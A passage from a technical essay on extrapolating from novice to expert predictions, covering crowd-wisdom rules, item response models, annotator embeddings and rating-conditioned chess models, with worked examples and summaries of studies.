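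How much the random error can grow depends heavily on how far apart the measurements' noise levels are. *Benchmarking Error Mitigation* (2026) calculates an upper limit on this growth by adding up the absolute values of the weights. The sum is 3.5 for noise at 1, 3 and 5 times the normal level, but 681 for noise at 1, 1.1, 1.25 and 1.5 times. The hospital also has to estimate how much worse its novices are, whereas physicists know by what factor they raised the noise.

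Labelers of similar skill cause the same problem. With error rates of 65 and 60 percent, the ideal weight is 13, and independent errors grow almost eighteenfold. A much weaker novice therefore seems better, unless the novice is only guessing and no longer shares the expert's mistakes. Contrastive decoding usually works better when the two language models differ more in size. Chang and colleagues suggest that a wider gap between the models supports extrapolating further, and that a very small model is less likely to get easy answers right, so subtraction is less likely to suppress them.

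Like a shared mistake, noise common to both estimates cancels in the difference between them, so the contrast does not enlarge it. This is a reason to produce both predictions with one network and change only the source tag. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, a weight of 3 increases the standard deviation by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 3.6 if they are uncorrelated.

### When one ability scales every answer

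Whether extrapolation can change the expert's mind depends on what skill does to the log-odds. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), propose a simple account called GLAD. Each labeler i has an ability α and each two-answer question j has an easiness β, which is always positive. The log-odds that the label is correct are their product:

log-odds of a correct label = α_i × β_j

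An ability of zero means the labels carry no information. A labeler with negative ability tends to give the opposite of the truth, out of malice or a consistent misunderstanding. As questions get harder, β approaches zero and every labeler's chance of being right approaches 50 percent.

Extrapolation fits this model exactly, because the extrapolated log-odds are the same β times an ability of α_novice + w(α_expert − α_novice). If the novice has ability 1 and the expert has ability 2, a weight of 2 imitates a labeler of ability 3 on both easy and hard questions. On a question with an easiness of 0.5, the novice, the expert and the imitated labeler would be right 62, 73 and 82 percent of the time.

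Yet extrapolation never changes the top answer. In this model, an expert with positive ability already favors the truth on every question, so extrapolation only raises the probability of that answer. The model cannot represent the tumor question, where a competent specialist favors the wrong diagnosis, and it would most likely return that diagnosis, as a majority vote would.

The exception is when even the best labeler has negative ability. With abilities of −2 and −1, any weight above 2 produces a positive ability. This case cannot be identified from the labels alone, because reversing the sign of every ability and switching every true answer leaves the probability of each observed label unchanged. Whitehill and colleagues address this by assuming in advance that abilities center on 1, and they let the user fix the answers to questions where the truth is known.

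GLAD is nevertheless useful for combining votes. Whitehill and colleagues had 20 online workers judge whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment, a distinction that depends on a muscle around the eyes. Two certified specialists supplied the reference answers. Majority voting agreed with them on 71.88 percent of the photographs and GLAD on 78.12 percent. GLAD estimates each labeler's ability and each photograph's easiness from how the labelers agree, and gives more weight to the votes of better labelers, so a skilled minority can outvote the rest.

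### When each answer has its own slope

Skill can overturn an answer if some answers attract people for reasons that have nothing to do with skill. Bock, in *Estimating item parameters and latent ability* (1972), introduced a model of this kind for multiple-choice tests, now known as the nominal response model. Every option k has an intercept d and a slope a, and a person of ability θ chooses it with probability

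p(k) ∝ exp(a_k θ + d_k)

The intercept measures how attractive the option is to a person of ability zero, by convention the average test-taker. The slope measures how the option's appeal changes with ability, relative to the other options. A lure has a high intercept and a low slope. GLAD is the special case of two options with equal intercepts, where people favor one option over the other only because it is right or wrong.

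Substituting the formula into the contrast cancels the intercepts and leaves a_k (θ_expert − θ_novice), plus a constant that is the same for every option. A weight of w therefore gives the predictions for a person of ability θ_novice + w(θ_expert − θ_novice). As w grows, the option with the largest slope eventually becomes the most probable, however improbable it was at first. At large weights, extrapolation picks the true option exactly when that option has the largest slope.

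The tumor question meets this condition. With the students at ability 0 and the endocrinologist at 1, the right answer's log-odds have an intercept of −1.39 and a slope of 1.19, so they turn positive at a weight of 1.17.

A fashionable theory can violate the condition. Suppose a patient's severe headaches are a side effect of her medicine. Students mostly blame stress. Specialists are better at spotting side effects, but they have also read about a newly described syndrome that few students have heard of. In this example, the slopes are 0 for stress, 1 for the medicine and 1.5 for the syndrome, and the intercepts, in the same order, are 2, 1 and −1.

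| Weight | Stress | Medicine (true) | New syndrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (students) | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| 1 (specialists) | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 2 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 3 | 8% | 57% | 35% |
| 4 | 2% | 49% | 49% |
| 5 | 1% | 37% | 62% |

As the weight increases, the correct answer's probability rises, peaks between weights of 2 and 3, and is then overtaken by that of the theory that only one specialist in ten believed. Testing only at a weight of 2 would have made the method look sound. Segado, Adair and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional Bayesian IRT method for discovering misconceptions from concept test data*, explain that any option whose slope lies between those of two others peaks and then fades, and that this pattern is common in real test data, though the option that fades is usually a wrong one.

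*Comparing item response theory models for ranking incorrect response options* (Smith, Kazmi and colleagues, 2024) fitted Bock's model to a 47-question test of Newtonian mechanics without using the answer key. In two independent collections of 12,388 and 9,875 completed tests, the correct option had the largest slope on every question. Under the model, a contrast between strong and weak students with a high enough weight would therefore pick the right answer to all 47 questions, including any that most students get wrong.

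This is encouraging evidence for the steepest-slope condition, but it comes from students learning a settled theory. Ability on such a test mostly means agreement with that theory, and the best students have little room to develop fashions of their own. Identifying which end of the model's scale represents higher skill also requires outside information, because reversing the sign of every slope and every ability leaves the predictions unchanged.

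The slopes of the wrong options were much less stable. On seven questions, the slope of the most popular wrong answer ranked highest among the wrong answers in one collection and lowest, or tied for lowest, in the other. Smith and colleagues suspect this is because a few students can greatly shift the estimates for rarely chosen options. This instability matters for extrapolation because the weight needed to recover the correct answer depends on the gap between its slope and that of its closest rival.

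A smell test provides a possible counterexample. In *Improving olfactory assessment*, Tolomeo, Ceraudo and colleagues (2026) analyzed 379 people who each sniffed 16 scented pens and picked the name of each scent from four options. For the leather-scented pen, the wrong answer "grass" became more common as ability rose, from 22.6 percent at average ability to 30.1 percent two units higher. The estimated slope for "grass" was 3.06, slightly above the slope of 3 that the analysis fixed for the correct answer. The authors suggest that people with a keen sense of smell may read too much into faint earthy notes.

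The 95 percent confidence interval for that slope runs from 2.1 to 4, so leather may well have the steeper slope. Even if the estimates are exact, they imply that leather remains the favorite until an ability of about 16, far beyond the range of −4 to 4 that Tolomeo and colleagues examined. At any realistic weight, the contrast would therefore keep the right answer here. But it would barely separate leather from grass, and would mainly eliminate the two options that people with a good sense of smell already reject.

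Ability may also have more than one dimension. Segado and colleagues fitted a version of Bock's model with several abilities to about 10,000 students' answers on another mechanics test. They found one broad dimension that tracked the total score and thirteen narrower ones tied to small sets of wrong answers. At least two of the narrower dimensions matched misconceptions already known to physics teachers. In such a model, the contrast between two people adds up their differences on every dimension. If the stronger student holds a misconception more firmly than the weaker student, extrapolation strengthens that misconception along with the correct physics.

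## Contrasts between groups of people in test scoring and crowd voting

Examiners compared strong and weak test-takers long before models could be trained to imitate either group. They rank test-takers by total score, take a group from the top and a group from the bottom, and count how often each group chose each option. An option's discrimination index is the share of the top group that chose it minus the share of the bottom group that did. This is the contrast between experts and novices, computed from real people's answers and using probabilities instead of log-probabilities.

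### The discrimination index

Small groups at the two extremes differ more in ability, but their counts are noisier. In 1939 the psychologist Truman Kelley recommended taking 27 percent from each end. If ability follows a bell curve, this makes the gap in ability largest relative to its random error. Comparing the top and bottom halves, or the top and bottom tenths, lowers that ratio by 11 to 13 percent. *Note on Construction of an Item Analysis Table* (Fan, 1952) provides a table that converts the two groups' success rates into separate measures of difficulty and discrimination.

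Suppose 370 people take a test, so that each group has 100 members. On one question, the answer key lists B as correct.

| Option | Top group | Bottom group | Discrimination index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 20% | −0.12 |
| B (listed as correct) | 22% | 45% | −0.23 |
| C | 62% | 18% | +0.44 |
| D | 8% | 17% | −0.09 |

A negative index for the listed answer and a large positive one for C suggest that somebody entered the wrong letter in the key. Someone who knows the subject still has to read the question to make sure.

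The index can favor C even when both groups prefer B. Suppose 50 percent of the top group and 65 percent of the bottom group choose B, while 38 and 12 percent choose C. The index is then −0.15 for B and +0.26 for C. Adding 1.5 times the index to the bottom group's shares gives C 51 percent and B about 43. Ranking options by the index alone is the limit of this extrapolation as the weight grows.

The index can mislead on easy questions. If 95 percent of the bottom group answer correctly, the right option's index cannot exceed 0.05. A rise from 95 percent in the bottom group to 99 percent in the top group gives an index of 0.04, and a rise from 45 to 80 percent gives 0.35, although both add roughly 1.6 to the log-odds.

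Small classes cause false alarms. In a class of 37, each group has only ten students. If strong students have a 60 percent chance of choosing the right answer and weak students have a 40 percent chance, the right answer still gets a negative index in about one class in eight.

A negative index can also appear in a large sample even when the key is correct. Strong candidates may overthink a simple question and find exceptions the examiner never considered. If the wording is ambiguous, they may see a case for a second option that weaker candidates miss. Rewriting the question may help in both cases, but switching the key to the option that strong candidates choose more often than weaker ones would give credit for misreading the question.

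The hardest problem to detect is that the total scores defining the top group come from the same answer key that the index is supposed to check. One wrong answer in a key of fifty barely changes who scores highest, and the examiner can leave a question out of the total when computing its index. But an examiner who believes an outdated theory may get many answers wrong in the same way. The top group then consists of people who share the theory, and the index supports the examiner's wrong answers. Fitting Bock's nominal response model without the key, as Smith and colleagues did, only partly avoids this circularity, because someone must still decide which end of the ability scale represents skill.

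### Answers that are more popular than people predict

The discrimination index requires answers to many questions to identify strong test-takers. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a rule that works on one question without a record of anyone's skill. Each respondent answers the question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, which receives a larger share of votes than the respondents predicted on average.

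One of their questions asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, probably because they know it as a large, historic city in the state. The capital is Harrisburg, and those who know this tend to realize that most people don't. So yes voters expect almost everyone to agree with them, and no voters also expect most people to vote yes. The actual share of yes votes is below the average prediction, so the rule selects "no". On a similar question, 68 percent of respondents said that Seattle is the capital of Washington, but the average prediction was 89 percent.

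The proof uses two possible worlds. Suppose 90 percent of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60 percent would vote yes if it were not. Respondents know both figures but don't know which world they live in. Each therefore predicts a share between 60 and 90 percent, closer to 90 the more confident they are that the answer is yes. Because Philadelphia is not the capital, the actual share is 60 percent, which is below the average prediction. The same reasoning works for any question whose right answer gets more votes than it would if it were wrong.

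Prelec and colleagues also prove that votes and confidence alone cannot identify the right answer, even with ideal respondents. They construct one model of the Philadelphia question and another of the question whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. Respondents' votes and confidence levels are the same in both models, and only their predictions differ.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
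|---|---|---|
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Yes voters' confidence in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| No voters' confidence in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The theorem relies on strong assumptions about respondents, who must apply Bayes' rule perfectly and know how common each piece of evidence would be in each world. It also assumes that, within any one world, each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's, that the crowd is infinitely large, and that not everyone votes for the right answer. Even if all this holds, the rule finds the answer that the respondents' evidence best supports, which is wrong if the evidence is misleading.

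Some departures from the ideal do little harm. Even if respondents consider only the world they think more likely, the right answer still gets a larger share of the vote than they predict on average. If some people find the prediction too difficult and say 50 percent, the result moves closer to the majority's answer.

With three or more options, more than one answer can get more votes than predicted. In that case, Prelec and colleagues score an answer A by multiplying its share of the votes by a sum of ratios, one for each answer B, including A itself. Each ratio is the share of votes that A's supporters predict for B, divided by the share that B's supporters predict for A. In the Philadelphia model, "no" scores 2 and "yes" scores 0.8.

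The extended rule requires each answer's supporters to consider it more likely than other respondents do. In one counterexample, supporters of the right answer give it a 40 percent chance, while supporters of a wrong answer give the right answer 45 percent and their own 55 percent. The rule would then select the wrong answer.

### Tests of the rule

Prelec and colleagues compared the rule with majority voting on 490 items in seven studies. Three groups answered the same 50 questions about state capitals, and online workers answered 80 general knowledge questions. Dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were malignant, and art professionals and graduate students each estimated the prices of 90 artworks. Overall, the rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting. On items where respondents also stated their confidence, it made 24.2 percent fewer errors than a confidence-weighted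 vote.

Errors fell by 48 percent on state capitals but by only 14 percent on general knowledge. Every state capitals question asked whether a state's most populous city was its capital, a format that invites one particular mistake. The researchers had chosen the general knowledge questions so that the majority in pilot tests was wrong about half the time. However, the online workers predicted a split between 40 and 60 percent on 81 percent of these questions, so their predictions rarely provided a basis for overturning the majority.

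In the art study, the surprisingly popular rule corrected a bias toward low prices that did not come from a simple misconception. Everyone knows that expensive works are rare, and each respondent who relies on this fact adds another vote for a low price. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 percent chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority vote did so only 10 percent of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50 to about 25 percent.

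Forecasts are a harder test because nobody knows the answer yet. During the 2017 American football season, about 100 online workers a week predicted the winners. When applied only to workers who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, the rule picked 174 of 256 winners and majority vote picked 172.5, counting ties as half. The rule did much worse when all the workers were included.

In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) repeated the football test, extended it to elections and basketball, and measured knowledge with quizzes.

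| Events | Forecasters | Majority correct | Surprisingly popular rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| 216 football games | Top fifth on a quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 election races | All online workers | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 110 election races | Self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| 110 election races | High scorers on a quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
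| 465 basketball games | Mostly fans from online forums | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule did best among forecasters with tested knowledge, but its advantage over the majority was 2.5 to 6.5 correct forecasts in each study. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. A statistical forecasting website outperformed every crowd in the table.

A small advantage is hard to detect even if it is real. Prelec and colleagues simulated ideal respondents who were right 75 percent of the time, so that the majority was right 86 percent of the time. With 50 questions and 30 respondents, only about 40 percent of the simulated studies found a statistically significant advantage for their rule.

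Later variants extend the rule to other kinds of votes. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) applies it to rankings of several alternatives and suggests that asking for more detailed predictions may help more than asking for more detailed votes. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) recovers a full ranking when each voter supplies only part of one. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) adapts the idea to voters who may answer strategically.

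### Predicted votes are not a novice's answers

The surprisingly popular rule resembles extrapolation, with the actual votes as the expert prediction and the predicted votes as the novice prediction. In the Seattle question, extending the log-odds from the predicted 89 percent "yes" through the actual 68 percent makes "no" the likelier answer at any weight above 1.56. The rule has no weight to choose and rejects the majority answer whenever that answer gets fewer votes than predicted, as if the weight were unlimited. If 95 percent of a real crowd answer an easy question correctly, but its members predict on average that 97 percent will, the rule selects the wrong answer.

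Predicted votes are nevertheless a different kind of evidence from a novice's answers. They are predictions about the whole crowd, including its experts, and experts make some of them. As Prelec put it in Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, "In the majority of cases the expert knows what the non-expert will think." Novices who gave only their own answers would not supply this knowledge. The two-world proof doesn't require novices, because its respondents can be equally skilled but have seen different evidence. Contrasting labelers requires a difference in skill but no predictions of other people's answers.

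Both methods can promote a minority's error. Suppose 20 percent of a crowd believe a false rumor and correctly expect 20 percent to believe it. The other 80 percent have barely heard of it and expect 5 percent to believe it. The average prediction is 8 percent, below the actual 20 percent, so the rumor is surprisingly popular. This breaks the assumption that all respondents know what the crowd would say in each world. Extrapolation has the same weakness, as when large weights promoted the new syndrome in the headache example.

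### Correcting for shared information

The art study's problem also affects numerical estimates. If everyone relies on the same public information, the crowd's average counts that information once per person and gives too little weight to what individuals know privately. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, ask each person for an estimate and for a guess at the average of the others' estimates. Their method, called pivoting, moves the crowd's average estimate away from the average of those guesses.

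Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, analyzes a model of theirs in which some people have only the shared information and others also have private information. Let s be the estimate that the shared information suggests, and let k be the fraction of the distance from s to the truth that the crowd's average covers. Ideal respondents know k, and each guesses that the others have moved, on average, a fraction k of the way from s to the respondent's own estimate. In a large crowd, this gives

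average estimate = s + k (truth − s)

average guess = s + k² (truth − s)

If the average guess is the novice and the average estimate is the expert, a weight of 1 + 1/k gives the true value. Suppose a meal has 1,000 calories, the shared information suggests 600, and k is one-half. The average estimate is then 800 and the average guess is 700, so a weight of 3 gives exactly 1,000. If k is one-quarter, the averages are 700 and 625, and a weight of 3 gives only 850.

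Since k cannot exceed 1, the ideal weight is always at least 2. Palley and Soll's cautious version, minimal pivoting, uses a weight of 2, while Rilling recommends 3. In the model, a weight w leaves 1 − (w − 1)k times the original error, so at worst a weight of 3 produces an equally large error in the opposite direction. Rilling proves that 3 is the largest weight that never increases a large crowd's expected squared error, whatever the value of k. A contrast between two labelers offers no comparable guarantee, because their answers don't show how much each thinks the others know.

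In all twelve sets of real estimates, a weight of 3 had a lower typical error than the plain average, and in eight sets it had the lowest typical error of the seven methods compared. For the calories in photographed meals, the typical error was 419 with the plain average, 399 with a weight of 2 and 382 with a weight of 3. Rilling also used the true answers to calculate the best weight for each set, which ranged from 2.5 to 8.8. These weights are much higher than the 1.25 that worked best in O'Brien and Lewis's test with language models. The average guess already contains some of the crowd's private knowledge, so it is close to the average estimate and the same correction requires a larger weight.

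For the meals, even the best weight lowered the typical error only to 353, so most of the error did not follow this pattern. A weight of 3 also did poorly in crowds of about five people, where chance strongly affects both averages. Palley and Satopää's *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* (2023) instead uses the guesses about others to weight each person's estimate separately. This method had a lower error than a weight of 3 in two of the twelve sets.

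Palley and Soll's coin experiment shows that an error in both averages limits the correction. Participants saw some flips of a biased coin and estimated its chance of landing heads. Their own estimates and their guesses of others' estimates both tended toward 50 percent, perhaps because they expected coins to be fair. Minimal pivoting helped most when the coin was close to fair and least when it almost always landed on the same side.

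## Moving along a reliability direction among labeler embeddings

Test scoring and crowd voting compare two groups or two averages. A model with an embedding for every labeler allows a finer comparison because it represents each labeler as a point in a space. Accuracy may rise along some direction in that space, called the reliability direction. The hospital could start from its best labeler's embedding, move further in that direction, and get the model's predictions for a labeler at the new point.

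### Finding the direction and following it

The procedure takes five steps:

1. Train the model together with one embedding, or vector, per labeler.
2. Estimate each labeler's accuracy, either from gold items or from how often the labeler agrees with the others.
3. Find the direction in which accuracy rises. One can subtract the average vector of the inaccurate labelers from that of the accurate ones, or fit a linear regression that predicts accuracy from the vectors.
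4. Add a multiple of this direction to the best labeler's vector.
5. Give the model a question together with the new vector, and read off the prediction.

Gold items are the safer basis for the second step, but they are scarce. *Towards Long-Term Annotators* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) computes each annotator's accuracy on past tasks with known answers and combines it with a learned embedding of eight numbers. A network uses both to merge several people's labels into one, and on average over 22 public datasets it outperformed the 11 other methods tested. It does not predict what a better annotator would say. One of the datasets has 825 annotators but known answers for only 333 of its 11,040 tasks, so a typical annotator has about three gold items. With three items, an accuracy estimate can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent.

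Liu and colleagues also record the standard deviation of each labeler's right and wrong answers to indicate how stable the accuracy is. When answers are simply right or wrong, the accuracy determines this number, so it is the same for nine right out of ten as for 900 out of 1,000. A regression for the reliability direction should also use the number of items each labeler answered, to give more weight to labelers whose accuracy is well measured.

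### When moving the vector equals extending the contrast

A network gives every answer a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. An answer's log-probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for all answers. Suppose the logit of answer k to question x depends linearly on the labeler's vector e:

logit_k(x, e) = a_k(x) + b_k(x) · e

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. This is Bock's nominal response model with several abilities instead of one. The intercept is a_k(x), and b_k(x) contains a slope for each number in the vector.

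As with a single ability, extending the output contrast to a weight of w gives the prediction for a labeler at

e_w = e_novice + w (e_expert − e_novice)

In a linear model, then, it makes no difference whether one moves the vector or extrapolates the outputs.

Fitting a direction v to many labelers helps avoid enlarging the best labeler's private quirks. Moving t steps along v from the best labeler gives the vector e_best + t v, and the result equals an output contrast with a weight of 1 + t against an invented novice at e_best − v. This novice has all of the best labeler's habits except those that lie along v, so the contrast doesn't enlarge the habits they share. A contrast between the endocrinologist and one particular student would enlarge every difference between them, including her private quirks. But the procedure still enlarges habits common to most of the accurate labelers, because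 those habits lie along v.

In a network with several layers, the logits usually don't change linearly with the vector. *You Are What You Annotate* multiplies each annotator's vector by a weight that depends on how well the vector matches the sentence, then adds the product to the model's representation of the text. Because this weight is itself proportional to the vector, doubling the vector quadruples the addition. For example, if the vectors are single numbers, 1 for the novice and 2 for the expert, the additions are 1 and 4. A contrast weight of 2, which moves twice the distance from novice to expert, gives a vector of 3 and an addition of 9, whereas extrapolating the additions linearly would give 7. The network then rescales the sum to a fixed spread, which shrinks the step by an amount that varies with the sentence.

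A bigger problem is that the training data doesn't constrain the network's behavior beyond the best labeler. Many networks contain units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. If a unit outputs zero for every labeler and question in the data, training never corrects it, and its effect on the answers stays close to what its random initialization produced. A vector beyond the best labeler's may activate that unit. Extending the output contrast avoids this risk because it runs the network only on two vectors seen in training and extrapolates from the outputs. If the two methods give very different answers, the network is responding nonlinearly, and a smaller step is safer.

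### What the vectors encode

Researchers developed annotator embeddings to predict disagreement, so they usually judge them by how well the model predicts each person's own labels. *You Are What You Annotate* tested them on eight language datasets with between 3 and 1,481 annotators. In the largest, people rated the sentiment of texts, labeling about 41 examples each. A mid-sized model correctly predicted 47.1 percent of these labels from the text alone. Adding a vector for each annotator raised this to 60.2 percent, and adding a second vector, the average of the embeddings of the labels that person chose on other examples, raised it to 64.6 percent.

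None of this shows which annotators are right. The second kind of vector represents how a person tends to choose labels, and on the sentiment data these vectors formed clusters with different mixes of demographic traits. A direction in that space could therefore run from one social group to another.

The vectors also did not help with annotators the model had never seen. On the sentiment data, accuracy for these annotators was 40.8 percent with an annotator vector and 43.9 percent without one. Accuracy fell by about one point or less on four other datasets. An extrapolated labeler is also new to the model, although its vector at least follows a trend.

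Annotators also often disagree about hate speech. In *AnnoBERT*, Yin, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) used a method from recommendation systems to describe each annotator by ten numbers that reflect the person's sensitivity to different topics. Six annotators had marked misogyny in Reddit posts, and twenty had labeled a second collection of texts meant to fool automatic detectors. The scores below are macro F1, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms and weights both classes equally.

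| Annotator information | Reddit posts | Texts meant to fool detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3 | 76.0 |
| Ten numbers from the recommendation method | 69.3 | 76.2 |
| Vectors learned together with the predictor | 66.4 | 64.8 |

The method in the last row corresponds to the first step of the procedure, and on the second dataset it did much worse than using no annotator information. Learning the vectors and the predictor together does not guarantee that the resulting space will be useful for extrapolation.

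On the Reddit posts, annotators who agreed more often tended to have vectors closer together (the correlation between agreement and distance was −0.40), but six annotators form only 15 pairs, so chance could easily produce a correlation this large. Yin and colleagues also tried making vectors directly from each person's record of labels. On the second dataset, these vectors mostly reflected how much each person had labeled. Three annotators had labeled almost 35 percent of the texts and were far apart from one another, while the other 17 were bunched together. If prolific annotators were also more accurate, the reliability direction in that space would largely measure workload.

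Annotators also differ in personal style. Of the four that Chen and colleagues studied, one wrote the longest explanations, and another most often used the first person and words like "might". A classifier given only such surface features identified the writer of a single explanation 50 percent of the time.

When Chen and colleagues trained a model to prefer one annotator's responses over another's, a classifier's average confidence that groups of imitations came from the intended annotator rose from 84.5 to 86.7 percent in one test. The share of imitated labels that matched the annotator's own fell from 63.8 to 62.7 percent. Chen and colleagues warn against over-amplifying recognizable markers, and they don't consider imitations more faithful because they are easier to recognize than the person's real writing.

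### Traits that rise together with accuracy

A regression that predicts accuracy will use any trait that correlates with accuracy. The hospital's most reliable labelers might share an annotation platform, a medical school or an age group. They might also have received easier questions. In Yin and colleagues' second dataset, each text was labeled only by the person who wrote it, so the labels alone are not enough to distinguish a person's skill from the difficulty of their texts.

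Answer length is a likely example. Suppose three labelers, Ana, Ben and Carla, are evenly spaced in medical skill, and the more skilled ones also write longer answers. On a fifth of the questions, the right answer is short ("No treatment needed") and the tempting wrong one is long. Length makes no difference on the rest.

Let skill and length (a taste for long answers) both be 0 for Ana, 1 for Ben and 2 for Carla. The log-odds of the right answer are 0.4 + 0.5 × skill on ordinary questions and 2 + 0.5 × skill − 1.2 × length on questions with a short right answer. Skill raises the log-odds equally on both kinds of question, but a taste for long answers lowers them on the second kind.

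| Labeler | Average length | Ordinary questions | Short right answer | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 words | 60% | 88% | 66% |
| Ben | 40 words | 71% | 79% | 73% |
| Carla | 60 words | 80% | 65% | 77% |
| One step past Carla | 80 words | 87% | 48% | 79% |
| Two steps past Carla | 100 words | 92% | 31% | 80% |

Overall accuracy keeps rising, so both steps would pass a test on mixed gold items. But the extrapolated labeler is now wrong on most questions with short answers, including ones that all three people usually got right.

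Skill and length rise together across these three labelers, so a regression on them cannot show whether skill or length improves accuracy. A fourth labeler as skilled as Carla and as brief as Ana would separate the two, because the direction from Ana to her would contain only skill. She would be right on 80 percent of ordinary questions and 95 percent of those with short answers. One step past her in that direction, the figures would be 87 and 97 percent. Recruiting labelers who break the pattern is therefore more useful than recruiting more who fit it.

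The hospital could also subtract length from the vectors before fitting the direction, but this removes only the markers it measured. Chen and colleagues removed every component of their explanation vectors that surface features could predict linearly, and the human annotators were still almost perfectly recognizable from groups of their explanations.

With few labelers, a regression can find a reliability direction where none exists. Yin and colleagues' vectors have ten numbers, so with six annotators, infinitely many directions fit any set of accuracies perfectly. With twenty annotators, the regression would on average appear to explain 53 percent of the variation in accuracy even if accuracy had nothing to do with the vectors. Embeddings in language models are often much longer. Those in the base version of BERT, a widely used model, have 768 numbers, more than the 496 annotators in one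 of the datasets in *You Are What You Annotate*. Penalizing large coefficients in the regression singles out one direction, but the penalty may influence the choice more than the data do. One check is to leave out the best labeler and see whether the direction fitted to the others points toward her embedding.

Using agreement instead of gold items creates a different bias. Suppose most labelers are right on seven questions out of ten and share the same wrong answer on the other three. A labeler who always sides with the majority has perfect agreement but is right only 70 percent of the time, while one who is right on every question agrees with the majority only 70 percent of the time. A direction fitted to agreement would therefore point away from the more accurate labeler and toward the less accurate one.

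### Demonstrators with estimated expertise

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, come close to the full procedure, for people and programs that demonstrate how to act. Their method, ILEED, learns one vector for each demonstrator and another for each situation. The two vectors determine the demonstrator's expertise ρ in that situation, a number between 0 and 1:

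ρ = σ(situation vector · demonstrator vector)

The function σ squeezes any number into that range. The model assumes that a demonstrator takes each action with probability

ρ × (best policy's probability) + (1 − ρ) / (number of actions)

so that imperfect demonstrators are a blend of the best policy and random choice. ILEED learns the best policy and everyone's expertise together, without gold items or rankings, and then acts according to the best policy.

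This amounts to moving every demonstrator's vector until their expertise, ρ, reaches 1. The squeezing function naturally limits how far ρ can rise, since doubling the score behind an expertise of 0.9 raises the expertise only to 0.99. But the move never changes the top choice, because ILEED, like REALM, assumes that errors are random.

ILEED nevertheless outperformed its best demonstrator in one experiment. Beliaev and colleagues joined three small computer games in a row and simulated three demonstrators, each expert at one game. In the other two games, a demonstrator acted expertly with a given probability and otherwise moved at random.

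| Chance of expert action outside own game | Best demonstrator's reward | ILEED's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.89 |

ILEED won when each demonstrator was weak outside one game and lost when all were competent. In every game, one of the three demonstrators already played at the expert level, so the win was what Abreu and colleagues call skill selection rather than an improvement on the best demonstrator.

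The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that a single direction can capture reliability. Each demonstrator's vector has a component for each skill, and the direction that raises expertise in one game may have no effect on expertise in another. A direction fitted to overall accuracy averages over these skills and may not improve the one a particular question requires.

Beliaev and colleagues also point out that the data may not determine the best policy uniquely. The estimated best policy could be a diluted version of an even more decisive one, with everybody's expertise lower than estimated. They prove that the best policy is uniquely determined under certain conditions if the situation vectors are known. If the vectors are unknown, it is unclear where to stop, just as it is when contrasting two predictions.

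ILEED recovered the order of skill among human players in chess endgames without seeing their ratings. Beliaev and colleagues divided the players into five groups by rating, and estimated expertise rose from 0.9207 in the weakest group to 0.9329 in the strongest. The two weakest groups differed by 0.0067, but the two strongest differed by only 0.0001. Because the trend is so flat at the top, it gives almost no basis for extrapolating beyond the best players.

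### Chess models that take a rating as input

Chess avoids some of these difficulties. Players have Elo ratings based on the results of their games, so no one has to estimate skill from how often players agree with each other. There are also millions of games, and the ratings give the direction from weaker to stronger players.

The model Allie, which Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained on 91 million games between people, represents a rating by a point on a straight line between two learned vectors. One vector stands for a rating of 500 and the other for 3000, near the top of human play. For a rating of k, the vector is

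e_k = e_500 + w (e_3000 − e_500), with w = (k − 500) / 2500

A rating of 3500 would correspond to a weight of 1.2. But in the paper's games against people, Allie received either its opponent's rating or a fixed 2500, both within the normal range.

Even there, the model fell short of the players it imitated. The table gives its estimated rating from games against opponents rated about 2500.

| Version of Allie | Performance |
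|---|---|
| Moves drawn at random from its predictions | 2136 |
| Most probable move, rating input fixed at 2500 | 2260 |
| Looks ahead by the same amount at every move | 2318 |
| Looks ahead further where people would think longer | 2528 |

The version in the first row roughly matched opponents rated up to about 2100, so the last 400 points of the rating input seem to have added little strength. Continuing along the line to 3500 would extend a trend that had nearly levelled off. It plausibly levelled off because strong players calculate future moves, while the network by itself chooses each move in a single pass. Adding search brought Allie level with 2500-rated opponents, but not above the strongest players.

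The second row is also a control for any future test. Always choosing the most probable move, an extreme form of sharpening, added 124 points without a higher rating input. As with the chess models that Zhang and colleagues trained without rating tags, an improvement at a rating input of 3500 would count as extrapolation only if it exceeded the gain from lowering the temperature.

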